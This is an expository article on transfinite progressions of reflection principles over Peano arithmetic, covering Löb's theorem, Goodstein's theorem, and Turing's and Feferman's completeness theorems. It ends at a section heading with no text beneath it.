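# Transfinite progressions of reflection principles as a model of extending self-trust

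## Formal theories, Löb's theorem and reflection principles

A reflection principle for a formal theory is a statement, or a family of statements, expressing that whatever the theory proves is true. Theorems of Kurt Gödel (1931) and Martin Löb (1955) imply that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves such a principle about itself. Someone who trusts the theory can still add the principle as a new axiom. The larger theory cannot prove its own reflection principle either, so she can add that one too, and continue through all the finite stages and beyond. Logicians call these sequences transfinite progressions. Alan Turing studied them in 1939, and Solomon Feferman studied a stronger version in 1962. Philosophers have since used them to model how a mathematician extends her trust in her own reasoning. Researchers on self-modifying agents have encountered such sequences in descending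 order, where each agent can trust only successors weaker than itself.

The usual starting point is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Suppose a mathematician reasons only from the axioms of PA. She will believe any statement once she has checked a PA-proof of it. It seems a very small step from there to the general claim that PA-proofs are reliable, but she cannot derive that claim, even though she can express most of it in the language of PA. Self-trust here means accepting a reflection principle for the theory one reasons with. Several such principles exist, and they differ greatly in strength, so it matters which one she accepts.

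### Proofs as numbers

The vocabulary of PA consists of 0, 1, addition, multiplication, equality, "less than", and the logical words. Its axioms are a few rules for adding and multiplying, together with the induction scheme, which supplies one axiom for each formula φ(x): if φ(0) holds, and φ(x+1) holds whenever φ(x) does, then φ(x) holds for every x. There are infinitely many axioms, but a program can recognise them. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines a theory as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence. The relevant theories here are those whose axioms a program can list. "PA proves φ" means that there is a finite list of formulas, ending in φ, in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic.

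Nothing in this vocabulary refers to proofs, so Gödel gave every sentence, and every finite list of sentences, a code number. Checking whether a given list is a PA-proof of φ is mechanical, and arithmetic can express any mechanical check as a relation between numbers. So there is an arithmetical formula for "u is the code of a PA-proof of φ". Putting "there is a u such that" in front of it gives the provability predicate, written □φ.

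A theory of arithmetic is sound if all its theorems are true of the natural numbers, and consistent if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Every sound theory is consistent, but the converse fails.

Logicians also classify sentences by their quantifiers. If a computer can settle ψ(x) for each particular x, then "for every x, ψ(x)" is a Π_1 sentence and "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is a Σ_1 sentence. Goldbach's conjecture and "PA does not prove φ" are both Π_1, and □φ is Σ_1. A Π_2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", for instance the claim that a certain program halts on every input. Π_n and Σ_n sentences continue the pattern with n alternating blocks of quantifiers.

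PA proves every true Σ_1 sentence, because one can find a witness and write out the computation that checks it as a proof. A consistent theory extending PA therefore proves no false Π_1 sentence. If it did, the sentence would have a counterexample, and the theory would contradict itself by also proving that it is a counterexample. For such theories, consistency thus amounts to soundness for Π_1 sentences. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) relies on this fact. Consistency does not guarantee that Σ_1 theorems are true, since a consistent theory can prove that a number with a certain property exists when there is no such number.

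### What PA does not prove about its own proofs

For any particular text u that the mathematician is shown, PA proves "if u is a PA-proof of φ, then φ". If u is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ and therefore the conditional. If it is not, PA proves that by checking u, and the conditional again follows. This argument no longer works when "there is a u" replaces the particular u. In *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, Nogina (2014) studies intermediate principles such as "if PA proves that u is a proof of φ, then φ", and shows that the principles form an infinite series of strictly increasing strength. At the bottom is the trivial principle about a given proof, which corresponds to trusting each proof on inspection, and at the top is "if φ is provable, then φ", which corresponds to trusting provability.

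If PA is consistent, it does not prove the top principle, □φ → φ, for every sentence φ. The logician Volker Halbach gives a short proof in his slides (Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*). By a construction of Gödel's, there is a sentence γ such that PA proves γ ↔ ¬□γ, so γ is equivalent to its own unprovability. Suppose that PA also proves □γ → γ. The equivalence gives □γ → ¬γ, so PA proves ¬□γ and therefore γ. But if PA proves γ, then □γ is a true Σ_1 sentence, and PA proves every such sentence. PA then proves both □γ and ¬□γ, which contradicts its consistency.

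Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as Walsh (2021) formulates it in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, states that no consistent theory with a computable list of axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic proves its own consistency. For PA, consistency is expressed by the sentence Con(PA), which means that PA does not prove 0 = 1. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, outlines the proof, which carries out inside the theory the reasoning that shows γ to be unprovable. If PA proved γ, it would also prove □γ, and so ¬γ; hence, if PA is consistent, it does not prove γ. Formalizing this argument in PA gives a proof of Con(PA) → ¬□γ, which is equivalent in PA to Con(PA) → γ. A PA-proof of Con(PA) would therefore yield a PA-proof of γ, and PA would be inconsistent.

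Löb's theorem goes further and settles the matter sentence by sentence:

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Löb's theorem has a short proof that applies the second incompleteness theorem to PA + ¬φ, as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) also observe in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, the formal statement that PA does not prove φ. If PA does not prove φ, then PA + ¬φ is consistent, because a contradiction derived from ¬φ would give a PA-proof of φ. This argument is elementary enough to formalize in PA, so PA + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves φ. Conversely, taking φ to be 0 = 1 in Löb's theorem gives the second incompleteness theorem.

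Löb's theorem restricts the mathematician more than one might have guessed. She cannot derive any instance of "whatever PA proves is true" that could be of use to her, and not just the instances for odd self-referential sentences like γ. For example, she can derive "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if she can prove Goldbach's conjecture.

None of this is a reason to doubt PA. The second theorem concerns what a given system can derive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* emphasises that it leaves open whether some other kind of argument can conclusively show that the system is consistent. For many theories, such an argument exists. The theorem also gives the promised example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent. It is unsound because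 it proves that there is a PA-proof of 0 = 1, and no such proof exists.

### Four statements of soundness

Let T be PA or some extension of it. Logicians work with four ways of stating that T is in order:

- The consistency statement, Con(T): T does not prove 0 = 1.
- Local reflection, Rfn(T): for each sentence φ, the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ".
- Uniform reflection, RFN(T): for each formula φ(x), the axiom "for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)".
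- Global reflection: the single sentence "everything T proves is true".

Global reflection comes closest to the ordinary thought, but the language of PA cannot express it. Alfred Tarski showed that no arithmetical formula defines truth for arithmetic (a result Freund (2021), in *Unprovability in Mathematics*, uses to explain why certain soundness arguments cannot be carried out in PA). Stating global reflection therefore requires a new predicate, "is true", and the principle's strength depends on the axioms for that predicate. Halbach's rule of thumb is that global reflection yields about as much as local or uniform reflection if the truth axioms only allow one to pass between "φ is true" and φ for arithmetical φ. If instead the axioms make truth respect the logical structure of sentences (a conjunction is true when both conjuncts are, and so on) and the truth predicate may be used in induction,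 then global reflection for PA can be proved and need not be added as an axiom. The axioms of PA are true and the rules of logic preserve truth, so by induction on the length of proofs every theorem is true.

The other three stay within arithmetic. Local reflection implies consistency, as the instance with 0 = 1 for φ shows. With ¬Con(PA) for φ, the axiom is "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent". Since Rfn(PA) also proves Con(PA), it proves that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, which means that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. PA + Con(PA) does not prove its own consistency, so local reflection is strictly stronger than Con(PA). Repeating the argument shows that PA + Con(PA) remains consistent when its own consistency statement is added, and so on for any finite number of steps. By a theorem of Goryachev, the Π_1 sentences that follow from local reflection are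 exactly those that follow from these finitely iterated consistency statements.

Local and uniform reflection differ more than they first appear to. Each axiom of local reflection covers a single sentence with no free variables. In uniform reflection, the variable x occurs both inside and outside the claim about provability, so one axiom covers φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Halbach reports from Feferman's work that, over PA, uniform reflection is equivalent to the scheme "if for every x PA proves φ(x), then for every x, φ(x)". He adds that this is not obviously just a statement of soundness, because it builds in a rule of inference with infinitely many premises, one for each number. A theorem of ordinary mathematics shows how much this rule adds, but explaining why the theorem is true requires ordinals.

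### Ordinals up to ε0

A well-ordering is a linear ordering in which every non-empty subset has a least element or, equivalently, in which there is no infinite descending sequence. The usual ordering of the natural numbers is a well-ordering, but that of the integers is not. Ordinals are the lengths of well-orderings. The finite ordinals 0, 1, 2 and so on come first, followed by ω, the length of the natural numbers in their usual order, and then ω+1, the length of that ordering with one more element added at the end. An ordinal of the form α+1 is called a successor. A nonzero ordinal that is not a successor, such as ω, is called a limit.

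Counting on from ω+1 leads to ω·2, later to ω², later to ω^ω, and then to taller towers such as ω^(ω^ω). The notation ω_k denotes the tower of k omegas, with ω_0 = 1. The first ordinal beyond all these towers is ε0, which is also the smallest ordinal β for which ω^β = β.

Every ordinal below ε0 has a unique Cantor normal form, written with ω, +, · and finite numbers, with exponents in the same notation. An example is ω^(ω+1) + ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. An algorithm can decide which of two such expressions stands for the larger ordinal, so PA can treat ordinals below ε0 as numbers that code expressions, and can state induction along them. Transfinite induction up to α, for a formula φ, is the principle that if φ holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then φ holds of every ordinal below α. TI(α) is the scheme of these principles for all formulas φ.

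### Goodstein's theorem

Write a number in base 2, and write the exponents in base 2 as well, and their exponents, until no number larger than 2 appears. Now replace every 2 by a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same thorough way, replace every 3 by a 4, subtract 1, and continue. The sequence starting from 3 runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the first few terms are these, with the ordinal that results from putting ω in place of the base:

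| Base | Term | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 = 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 = 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 = 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 = 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 = 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The terms keep growing for an extremely long time, but Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The sequence starting from 4 takes a number of steps that has over 121 million digits. The right-hand column shows why the sequences end. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces the base whatever it is, and subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. A sequence that never reached 0 would therefore give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

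The theorem has an odd history, which Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, reconstructs from letters. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 for a wider class of sequences, in which the base may jump by arbitrary amounts. His first draft also claimed that it was unprovable in number theory. The referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that a statement about arbitrary sequences cannot even be expressed in the system in question, and Goodstein took the claim out. The special sequences described above, with the base going up by 1, are expressible, and Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove that they all end. (*Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) points out that most articles use "Goodstein sequence" for the special case only.)

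Let G(n) be the formula "the sequence from n reaches 0". This formula is Σ_1, so Goodstein's theorem, "for every n, G(n)", is Π_2. For each particular n, G(n) is a true Σ_1 sentence, so PA proves it. For n = 4, a proof by direct calculation would be absurdly long, but a better method works for every n. Let φ(α) be the formula "any such sequence whose current term has ordinal α, whatever the current base, reaches 0". PA easily proves that φ(α) holds if φ holds for all smaller ordinals. The ordinal of n in base 2 is below some tower ω_k, so transfinite induction up to ω_k is enough for PA to prove G(n).

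Peano arithmetic proves transfinite induction up to each exponential tower ω_k by a method due to Gerhard Gentzen. Given a formula φ, the method forms a new formula φ′(α): "for every β, if φ holds everywhere below β, then φ holds everywhere below β + ω^α". If φ holds at an ordinal whenever it holds at all smaller ones, then φ′ has the same property. Hence induction up to α for φ′ gives induction up to ω^α for φ, and each repetition of the step adds one exponent to the tower. Each repetition also adds a quantifier over β, so the proof for ω_k uses induction axioms whose complexity rises with k.

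As Frittaion (2022) makes explicit in *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic*, the recipe for writing these proofs is simple and uniform. PA can verify that the recipe works, so it proves that, for every n, PA proves G(n), but it does not prove that G(n) holds for every n.

Since PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, there is a model of PA, meaning a structure that satisfies all its axioms, in which some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0. That sequence cannot start from an ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on), because PA proves that the sequence from each ordinary number ends. It must start from one of the extra, infinitely large elements that such a model contains. *Slow Reflection* (2016) builds models from the same contrast, using a very fast-growing function that has a value at each ordinary number in every model of PA, although PA does not prove that it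 has a value everywhere.

### Which principles settle it

If the mathematician accepts that PA is consistent and adds Con(PA) to her axioms, she still cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. She cannot prove it even if she goes further and adds all of Rfn(PA).

Everything that local reflection adds to PA follows from PA together with true Π_1 sentences. *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on proof theory, gives a short proof. Each added axiom has the form "if PA proves φ, then φ". If PA does not prove φ, then "PA does not prove φ" is a true Π_1 sentence, and it trivially implies the axiom. If PA does prove φ, then PA also proves the axiom, because the axiom follows from φ. The same argument works for any number of repeated applications of local reflection.

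Adding a true Π_1 sentence ψ to PA yields no new provably total functions, as Freund (2020) explains in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength*. A computable function is provably total in a theory if the theory proves, for some program that computes it, that the program gives a value for every input. Suppose PA + ψ proves that a certain program always halts. We can change the program so that it also searches for a counterexample to ψ and stops if it finds one. PA alone proves that the altered program always halts. Since ψ is true, the search never succeeds, and the altered program computes the same function as before.

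Goodstein's theorem implies that the function taking n to the number of steps its Goodstein sequence needs to reach 0 is total, but this function grows too fast for PA to prove that. Logicians measure the growth of computable functions against a scale F_α, with one function for each ordinal α up to ε0, and every function that PA proves total falls below some F_α with α smaller than ε0. E. A. Cichon showed in 1983, by an argument that Rathjen summarises, that the step-counting function is on the level of F_ε0. So PA does not prove it total under any description, even with any number of true Π_1 sentences added, and adding consistency or local reflection does not change this.

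PA proves that for every n, PA proves G(n). One of the axioms of RFN(PA) is "for every n, if PA proves G(n), then G(n)". So PA with uniform reflection added proves "for every n, G(n)".

This used only uniform reflection for Σ_1 formulas. *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* (2016) gives a finer version for the fragments of PA that allow induction only for Σ_k formulas. Uniform Σ_1-reflection for such a fragment is equivalent to the totality of the function F at ω_k. Each increase in the induction one trusts requires accepting a faster-growing function as total.

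Local reflection still yields a combinatorial statement that PA does not prove. Freund shows that, over PA, local reflection for Σ_2 sentences is equivalent to a statement about finite binary trees: for every set of such trees that a program can list, there are finitely many trees in the set such that every other tree in the set contains a copy of one of them. Adding this statement to PA does not make any more functions provably total.

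### Uniform reflection as transfinite induction

How much does RFN(PA) add altogether? Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy answered this in 1968. PA with uniform reflection for PA proves the same theorems as PA with transfinite induction up to ε0:

> PA + RFN(PA) = PA + TI(ε0).

Frittaion gives the equation as a special case of a more general theorem and sketches a proof for theories that also cover sets of numbers. The proof for PA is similar. Its left-to-right direction repeats the argument about Goodstein's theorem with an arbitrary formula in place of φ. PA proves that for every k, PA proves transfinite induction up to ω_k. Uniform reflection then gives transfinite induction up to ω_k for every k. Since every ordinal below ε0 lies below some ω_k, this gives transfinite induction up to ε0.

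The converse is harder to prove. Suppose PA proves φ(n). Gentzen's successors turn this finite proof into an infinite one, replacing the induction axioms with the rule that infers "for every x, ψ(x)" from the infinitely many premises ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. They then eliminate the lemmas from the infinite proof, so that every formula left in it is part of φ(n). This makes the proof much taller, but its height is still an ordinal below ε0. Because the remaining formulas have limited complexity, an arithmetical formula can define truth for them, in spite of Tarski's theorem. Transfinite induction on the height then shows that every line of the proof is true, including φ(n).

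Among other things, this yields the consistency of PA, which Gentzen had already proved in the 1930s. In Rathjen's version, a very weak base theory proves that if no primitive recursive computation produces an infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε0, then PA is consistent. PA proves transfinite induction up to each tower, but by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove it for all of them at once.

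A similar result holds for elementary arithmetic (EA), a weak theory with the basic rules of calculation and almost no induction, and its short proof shows clearly what uniform reflection does. For any formula φ(x) and each number n, there is a proof in pure logic that if φ(0) holds, and φ(x) implies φ(x+1) for every x, then φ(n) holds. The proof applies the second assumption n times. EA proves that such a proof exists for every n. Uniform reflection for EA turns this into the statement that, under the same two assumptions, φ(n) holds for every n, which is the induction axiom for φ. EA + RFN(EA) thus proves every induction axiom, and it is in fact equivalent to PA. A mathematician who hesitates to add RFN(PA) might consider that the induction axioms she already uses are what someone would get by trusting EA in the same sense.

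### Repeating the step

Nothing prevents her from treating PA + RFN(PA) as she treated PA. It is a theory with a computable list of axioms, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove its own reflection principle, and she can add that. A progression based on uniform reflection is what results from carrying on in this way along the ordinals. Write T(α) for the theory at stage α. Then:

- T(0) is PA.
- T(α+1) is T(α) together with RFN(T(α)).
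- If λ is a limit ordinal, T(λ) is the union of all the theories T(α) with α below λ.

Turing's progressions used forms of local reflection, and one can also use consistency statements; the clauses are otherwise the same. With uniform reflection, T(1) is PA + TI(ε0), and by the general form of Kreisel and Lévy's theorem, T(2) is PA + TI(ε1), where ε1 is the next ordinal after ε0 that satisfies ω^β = β.

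If a stage is sound, then the reflection axioms for it are true, and the next stage is sound. A union of sound theories is sound, so every theory in the progression is sound if PA is. Consistency does not carry over in the same way. The unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but Halbach points out that adding its own consistency statement to it produces a contradiction. Moving safely to the next stage therefore requires a stronger belief than that the current theory is consistent, and philosophers dispute whether accepting a theory commits anyone to that stronger belief.

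At the first limit, T(ω) is the union of the theories T(n) for finite n. Any single proof in T(ω) uses only finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some T(n). The next stage, T(ω+1), adds RFN(T(ω)). To write RFN(T(ω)) as a set of arithmetical sentences, one has to pick a particular program that lists the axioms of T(ω). This choice, which goes with the choice of a notation for the ordinal, affects what T(ω+1) proves.

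## Turing's ordinal logics and Feferman's completeness theorem

The choice of program for the axioms of T(ω) matters because two programs can list the same axioms even though PA does not prove that they do. Reflection axioms that use one program can then be much stronger than those that use the other.

This can happen even with PA. Take a program that lists the axioms of PA and, between one axiom and the next, looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If it finds one, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. Let PA′ be the theory with the axioms on this list. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, PA′ has the same axioms as PA. But PA proves that if there is a counterexample, PA′ is inconsistent, so PA + Con(PA′) proves Goldbach's conjecture. (The trick is in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for an arbitrary Π_1 sentence.)

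PA has a standard description, and each finite stage inherits one from the stage before. At a limit stage, someone has to choose among many programs that list the infinitely many earlier theories. Turing insisted in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) that different rules for generating the same sequence of earlier systems give different limit systems.

### Notations for ordinals

A progression that runs past ω therefore has to attach its theories to descriptions of ordinals. Turing called such a progression an ordinal logic. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines the term as any uniform, effective way of associating a formal system with each effective representation of an ordinal. Turing's representations were formulas of Alonzo Church's lambda calculus. Later authors mostly use a system called O, due to Stephen Kleene, in which the representations are numbers. *Truth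 and Turing* gives its rules:

- 0 is a notation for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a notation for α, then suc(a) is a notation for α+1.
- If the program with code e halts on every input, and its outputs e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on are notations, each below the next, then lim(e) is a notation for the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs.

Here a is below suc(a), each output e(n) is below lim(e), and the ordering is transitive. One can take suc(a) to be 2^a and lim(e) to be 3·5^e, so the notations for the first five ordinals are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 16.

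Each finite ordinal has exactly one notation. The ordinal ω has infinitely many, because one program may list the notations for all the finite ordinals, another may list every second one, and a third may do irrelevant computation before each output. An ordinal has a notation exactly when it is computable, meaning that it is the length of a well-ordering that a program can decide.

A program can list the notations below any given b in O, but no program can decide which numbers belong to O. Turing proved the corresponding fact for the formulas he used to represent ordinals. If a program could recognise these formulas, another program could list them all, and the sum of the ordinals on the list would also have a formula. That formula would represent an ordinal greater than any on the list, so the list would be incomplete. No formula of arithmetic even defines O, and any definition has to quantify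 over infinite sets or sequences of numbers.

### One formula for all the stages

Write T_a for the theory at the notation a. The reflection axioms at one stage mention provability at earlier stages, and the axioms of those stages mention provability at stages earlier still. So a single formula has to describe the axioms of all the stages at once. Pakhomov and colleagues obtain one by the same construction of Gödel's that produced the sentence γ. Adapted to notations, it is a formula Ax(x, y), read "y is an axiom of stage x", for which PA proves:

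> Ax(x, y) holds if and only if y is an axiom of PA or, for some z below x, y is a reflection axiom for stage z.

A reflection axiom for stage z contains the clause "stage z proves φ", which contains the formula Ax with z as its first argument. Ax is Σ_1, so for each x a program can list the axioms of stage x. For notations in O, this gives the same successor and limit steps as before.

The definition assigns a theory to every number x, whether or not x is in O. When x is outside O, the theory may be inconsistent. For example, if the first output of a program e is suc(lim(e)), then lim(e) is below suc(lim(e)), which is below lim(e), so lim(e) is below itself. The theory at lim(e) therefore has reflection for itself among its axioms. It proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem.

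### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing's proof uses this kind of defect. Stated in terms of O, his result is that for every true Π_1 sentence θ there is a notation a for ω+1 such that T_a proves θ. The proof works whether the progression adds consistency statements, local reflection or uniform reflection.

Let θ be "for every x, ψ(x)", where a computer can settle each ψ(x). The program e does the following:

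> On input n, check ψ(0), …, ψ(n). If all hold, output the notation for the finite ordinal n. Otherwise, output suc(lim(e)).

The program refers to its own code e. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that one can write such programs.

Suppose θ is true. Then the program never finds a counterexample, so it lists the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Hence lim(e) is an ordinary notation for ω, and suc(lim(e)) is a notation for ω+1.

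Now suppose θ is false and m is the first counterexample. On input m, the program outputs suc(lim(e)). As before, lim(e) is then below itself, and the theory at lim(e) is inconsistent.

The reasoning in this second case is elementary enough for PA to carry out, so PA proves that if θ is false, the theory at lim(e) is inconsistent. Equivalently, PA proves that if the theory at lim(e) is consistent, then θ is true. The theory at suc(lim(e)) extends PA and proves that the theory at lim(e) is consistent, so it proves θ.

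When Turing's original program finds a counterexample, it instead outputs a formula that converts into its own successor by the rules of the lambda calculus. This has the same effect.

### What the theorem is worth

Turing remarked at once that the completeness theorem is "of no value", taking as his example Fermat's last theorem, which was still open in 1939. If θ is Goldbach's conjecture and it is true, the theory at suc(lim(e)), just past ω, proves it. But to use that theory, a mathematician has to accept that suc(lim(e)) is a notation in O. The program was written so that lim(e) is in O if θ is true and outside O if θ is false, so accepting the notation already amounts to accepting θ.

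The recipe turns any Π_1 sentence, true or false, into a number a such that T_a proves the sentence. If the sentence is false, T_a proves it because T_a is inconsistent. The recipe does not help us tell whether the sentence is true.

The infinitely many reflection axioms below ω contribute nothing either. The proof uses only the odd description of T(ω), and an odd description of PA, such as PA′, would have worked just as well. The theorem needs the ordinal ω+1 because each finite ordinal has only one notation, so ω is the first ordinal where the choice of notation can introduce an odd description. Adding Con(PA′) to PA is no better a way to prove Goldbach's conjecture than adding the conjecture itself.

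With a complete ordinal logic, the only non-mechanical steps in a proof would be recognizing that certain formulas represent ordinals, which Turing assigned to intuition. He had hoped to use large ordinals with simple descriptions, but his completeness proofs produced small ordinals with complicated and artificial descriptions. He even wrote down an ordinal logic, called Comp, that is trivially complete and uses only representations of ω. He thought such a completeness proof could show only that any objection to an ordinal logic has to rest on something subtler than incompleteness.

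### Theories that depend on the notation

Turing also hoped to classify theorems by depth, meaning the smallest ordinal at which a theorem becomes provable. This makes sense only if all notations for the same ordinal give the same theory, a property he called invariance. The progressions are invariant up to ω, because all notations for ω lead to the same union of finite stages, but they are not invariant at ω+1. If all notations for ω+1 gave the same theory, that theory would prove every true Π_1 sentence, including its own consistency statement. This contradicts Gödel's theorem, because the theory would be consistent and have a computable list of axioms.

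Choosing a different ordinal logic does not help. Turing showed that no ordinal logic can be invariant and also prove strictly more at each larger ordinal. Suppose one did, and let B be a sentence that it proves at ω^ω+1 but not at ω^ω. Take any Π_2 sentence A, "for every x there is a y such that ...". A program can search for a suitable y for x = 0, then x = 1, and so on. As it searches, it builds an ordering whose length passes ω^n once it has dealt with n cases. If A is true, the ordering grows to length ω^ω. If A is false, the search never gets past some x, and the ordering stops at a smaller length. The ordering is a well-ordering in both cases, so the notation is valid. By invariance, the system one step after this ordering proves B if and only if A is true. A program could then list exactly the true Π_2 sentences, which is impossible.

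(The argument uses Turing's broader class of representations, which covers arbitrary computable well-orderings. He proved a version for notations like Kleene's as well.)

Turing also gave an invariant ordinal logic, which extends the logic of *Principia Mathematica* with further and further types, that is, levels of sets of sets. It gains nothing after ω. Any one proof uses only finitely many types, so one can renumber them, and whatever the system proves about numbers at any ordinal it already proves at ω.

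### What Turing expected

Accounts of what Turing conjectured differ. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, he conjectured that iterated local reflection reaches every true arithmetical sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and *Truth and Turing* both report a narrower aim, completeness for Π_2 sentences.

Turing's text supports the narrower reading. He defines a "number-theoretic theorem" as a statement that a certain primitive recursive function (a simple kind of computable function) takes the value 0 infinitely often. He shows that these are the statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", with a primitive recursive condition, so they are Π_2. He concedes in a footnote that this is a rather restricted sense of the term. His definition of completeness refers only to number-theoretic theorems. He writes that one should expect the ordinal logic built on local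 reflection to be complete, and that he cannot prove this but can prove completeness for the simpler Π_1 theorems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Turing's new axioms as local reflection for Π_2 sentences only. His own formula for them has no such restriction, although he treats only the Π_2 sentences as significant. He also started from the system P, Gödel's streamlined version of *Principia Mathematica*, rather than from the much weaker PA.

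### Local reflection misses a Π_2 truth

Feferman showed in 1962 that even the narrower expectation was wrong. Let T* be PA together with all true Π_1 sentences. Iterating local reflection proves only theorems of T*, however often one repeats it and whichever notations in O one uses.

T* is sound, but no program can list its axioms, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it directly. The construction of γ still works, however. The formula "T* proves φ" is Σ_2, because it means that there is a proof of φ in which every axiom is either an axiom of PA or a true Π_1 sentence. Let γ* be a sentence equivalent to "T* does not prove γ*", which is then Π_2. If γ* were false, T* would prove it, but T* proves nothing false. So γ* is a true Π_2 sentence that T* does not prove. No stage of the progression based on local reflection proves it either.

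Goodstein's theorem is a less artificial example. With PA as the starting theory, local reflection does not prove it at any notation in O, even one constructed with the theorem in mind, because it does not follow from PA and true Π_1 sentences. The counterexample γ* also works for Turing's own starting theory P, as long as P is sound for Π_2 sentences, because the argument assumes nothing else about the starting theory.

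### Feferman's completeness theorem

With uniform reflection, everything changes:

> For every true sentence φ of arithmetic there is a notation a in O such that iterating uniform reflection from PA up to a gives a theory that proves φ.

Feferman's notations stand for ordinals below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). His difficult proof builds on a theorem by Joseph Shoenfield about infinitely long proofs and applies the recursion theorem in increasingly intricate ways to produce odd descriptions of theories.

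One of the newer proofs by Pakhomov and colleagues makes it easier to see why uniform reflection can do so much more. It uses a result that Kurt Schütte published in 1956. Given a sentence φ, one searches for a proof by taking φ apart. To prove "θ or χ", one tries to prove at least one of them. To prove "there is an x such that θ(x)", one tries one number after another. To prove "for every x, θ(x)", one splits the search into infinitely many branches, one for each θ(n). A branch ends when it reaches a true numerical statement. The result is a tree, and Schütte showed that every branch ends if and only if φ is true. If φ is true, the tree is an infinitely long proof of it.

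Uniform reflection can reproduce such a proof in finite steps. Suppose the search has reached "for every x, θ(x)", and for each n some earlier stage of the progression proves θ(n). PA can verify this for all n together, since the tree follows a simple rule. The next stage contains the axiom "for every x, if the earlier theory proves θ(x), then θ(x)", so it proves "for every x, θ(x)". Local reflection has no axiom that covers infinitely many sentences at once, so the argument fails at this step.

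### A proof in three steps

Pakhomov and colleagues also give a short proof that uses orderings in place of notations in O. Each is a linear ordering of numbers that a program can decide and that PA proves to be linear. It need not be a well-ordering, but if it isn't, the theories along it may be unsound. The proof uses the theory ACA_0, which covers sets of numbers as well as numbers and includes axioms stating that every arithmetical formula defines a set. ACA_0 proves the same sentences of arithmetic as PA.

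The first step turns an arbitrary sentence φ into an ordering L such that ACA_0 proves:

> φ is true if and only if L is a well-ordering.

φ is false if and only if there is a function f that, given the values of the preceding variables, supplies a number for each existential quantifier in ¬φ so that the rest of the formula holds. The finite beginnings of candidates for f that have not yet failed form a tree, in which longer beginnings extend shorter ones. An infinite branch is a function f that never fails, so φ is true if and only if the tree has no infinite branch. We can turn the tree into a linear ordering by placing each node after all of its extensions and ordering nodes on different branches from left to right. An infinite branch then becomes an infinite descending sequence. Conversely, ACA_0 proves that any infinite descending sequence yields an infinite branch.

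Next, the proof replaces the statement that L is a well-ordering with transfinite induction along L for arithmetical formulas, because the original statement is about sets and cannot be expressed in the language of PA. The same arithmetical sentences remain provable. Any model of PA in which transfinite induction along L holds becomes a model of ACA_0 when we add, as its sets, all the collections that arithmetical formulas define in it, and L is a well-ordering in the enlarged model. Hence PA with transfinite induction along L proves φ.

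It remains to show that iterating uniform reflection along L, with one more element added on top, proves transfinite induction along L. Pakhomov and colleagues use Löb's theorem, since a proof by induction along L would assume what is in question. Let S be the statement "for every such ordering, the theory at stage a proves transfinite induction up to b, for each b below a". Suppose that PA proves S, and take any b below a. Then PA proves that for every c below b, stage b proves transfinite induction up to c. Stage a includes uniform reflection for stage b, so it proves transfinite induction up to every c below b, and therefore up to b. Since b was arbitrary, S is true.

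This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", and by Löb's theorem PA proves S. Löb's theorem, which kept the mathematician from trusting her own proofs in the previous section, here lets her avoid an induction that she could not justify.

The third step does not assume that L is a well-ordering, so if φ is false, the theory along L still proves φ and is unsound. The circularity in Turing's theorem is therefore present here too, and it is explicit, because ACA_0 proves that φ is equivalent to the statement that L is a well-ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise concludes that, in Feferman's original theorem, recognising that a suitable notation a belongs to O is at least as hard as recognising that φ is true.

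### How far one has to iterate

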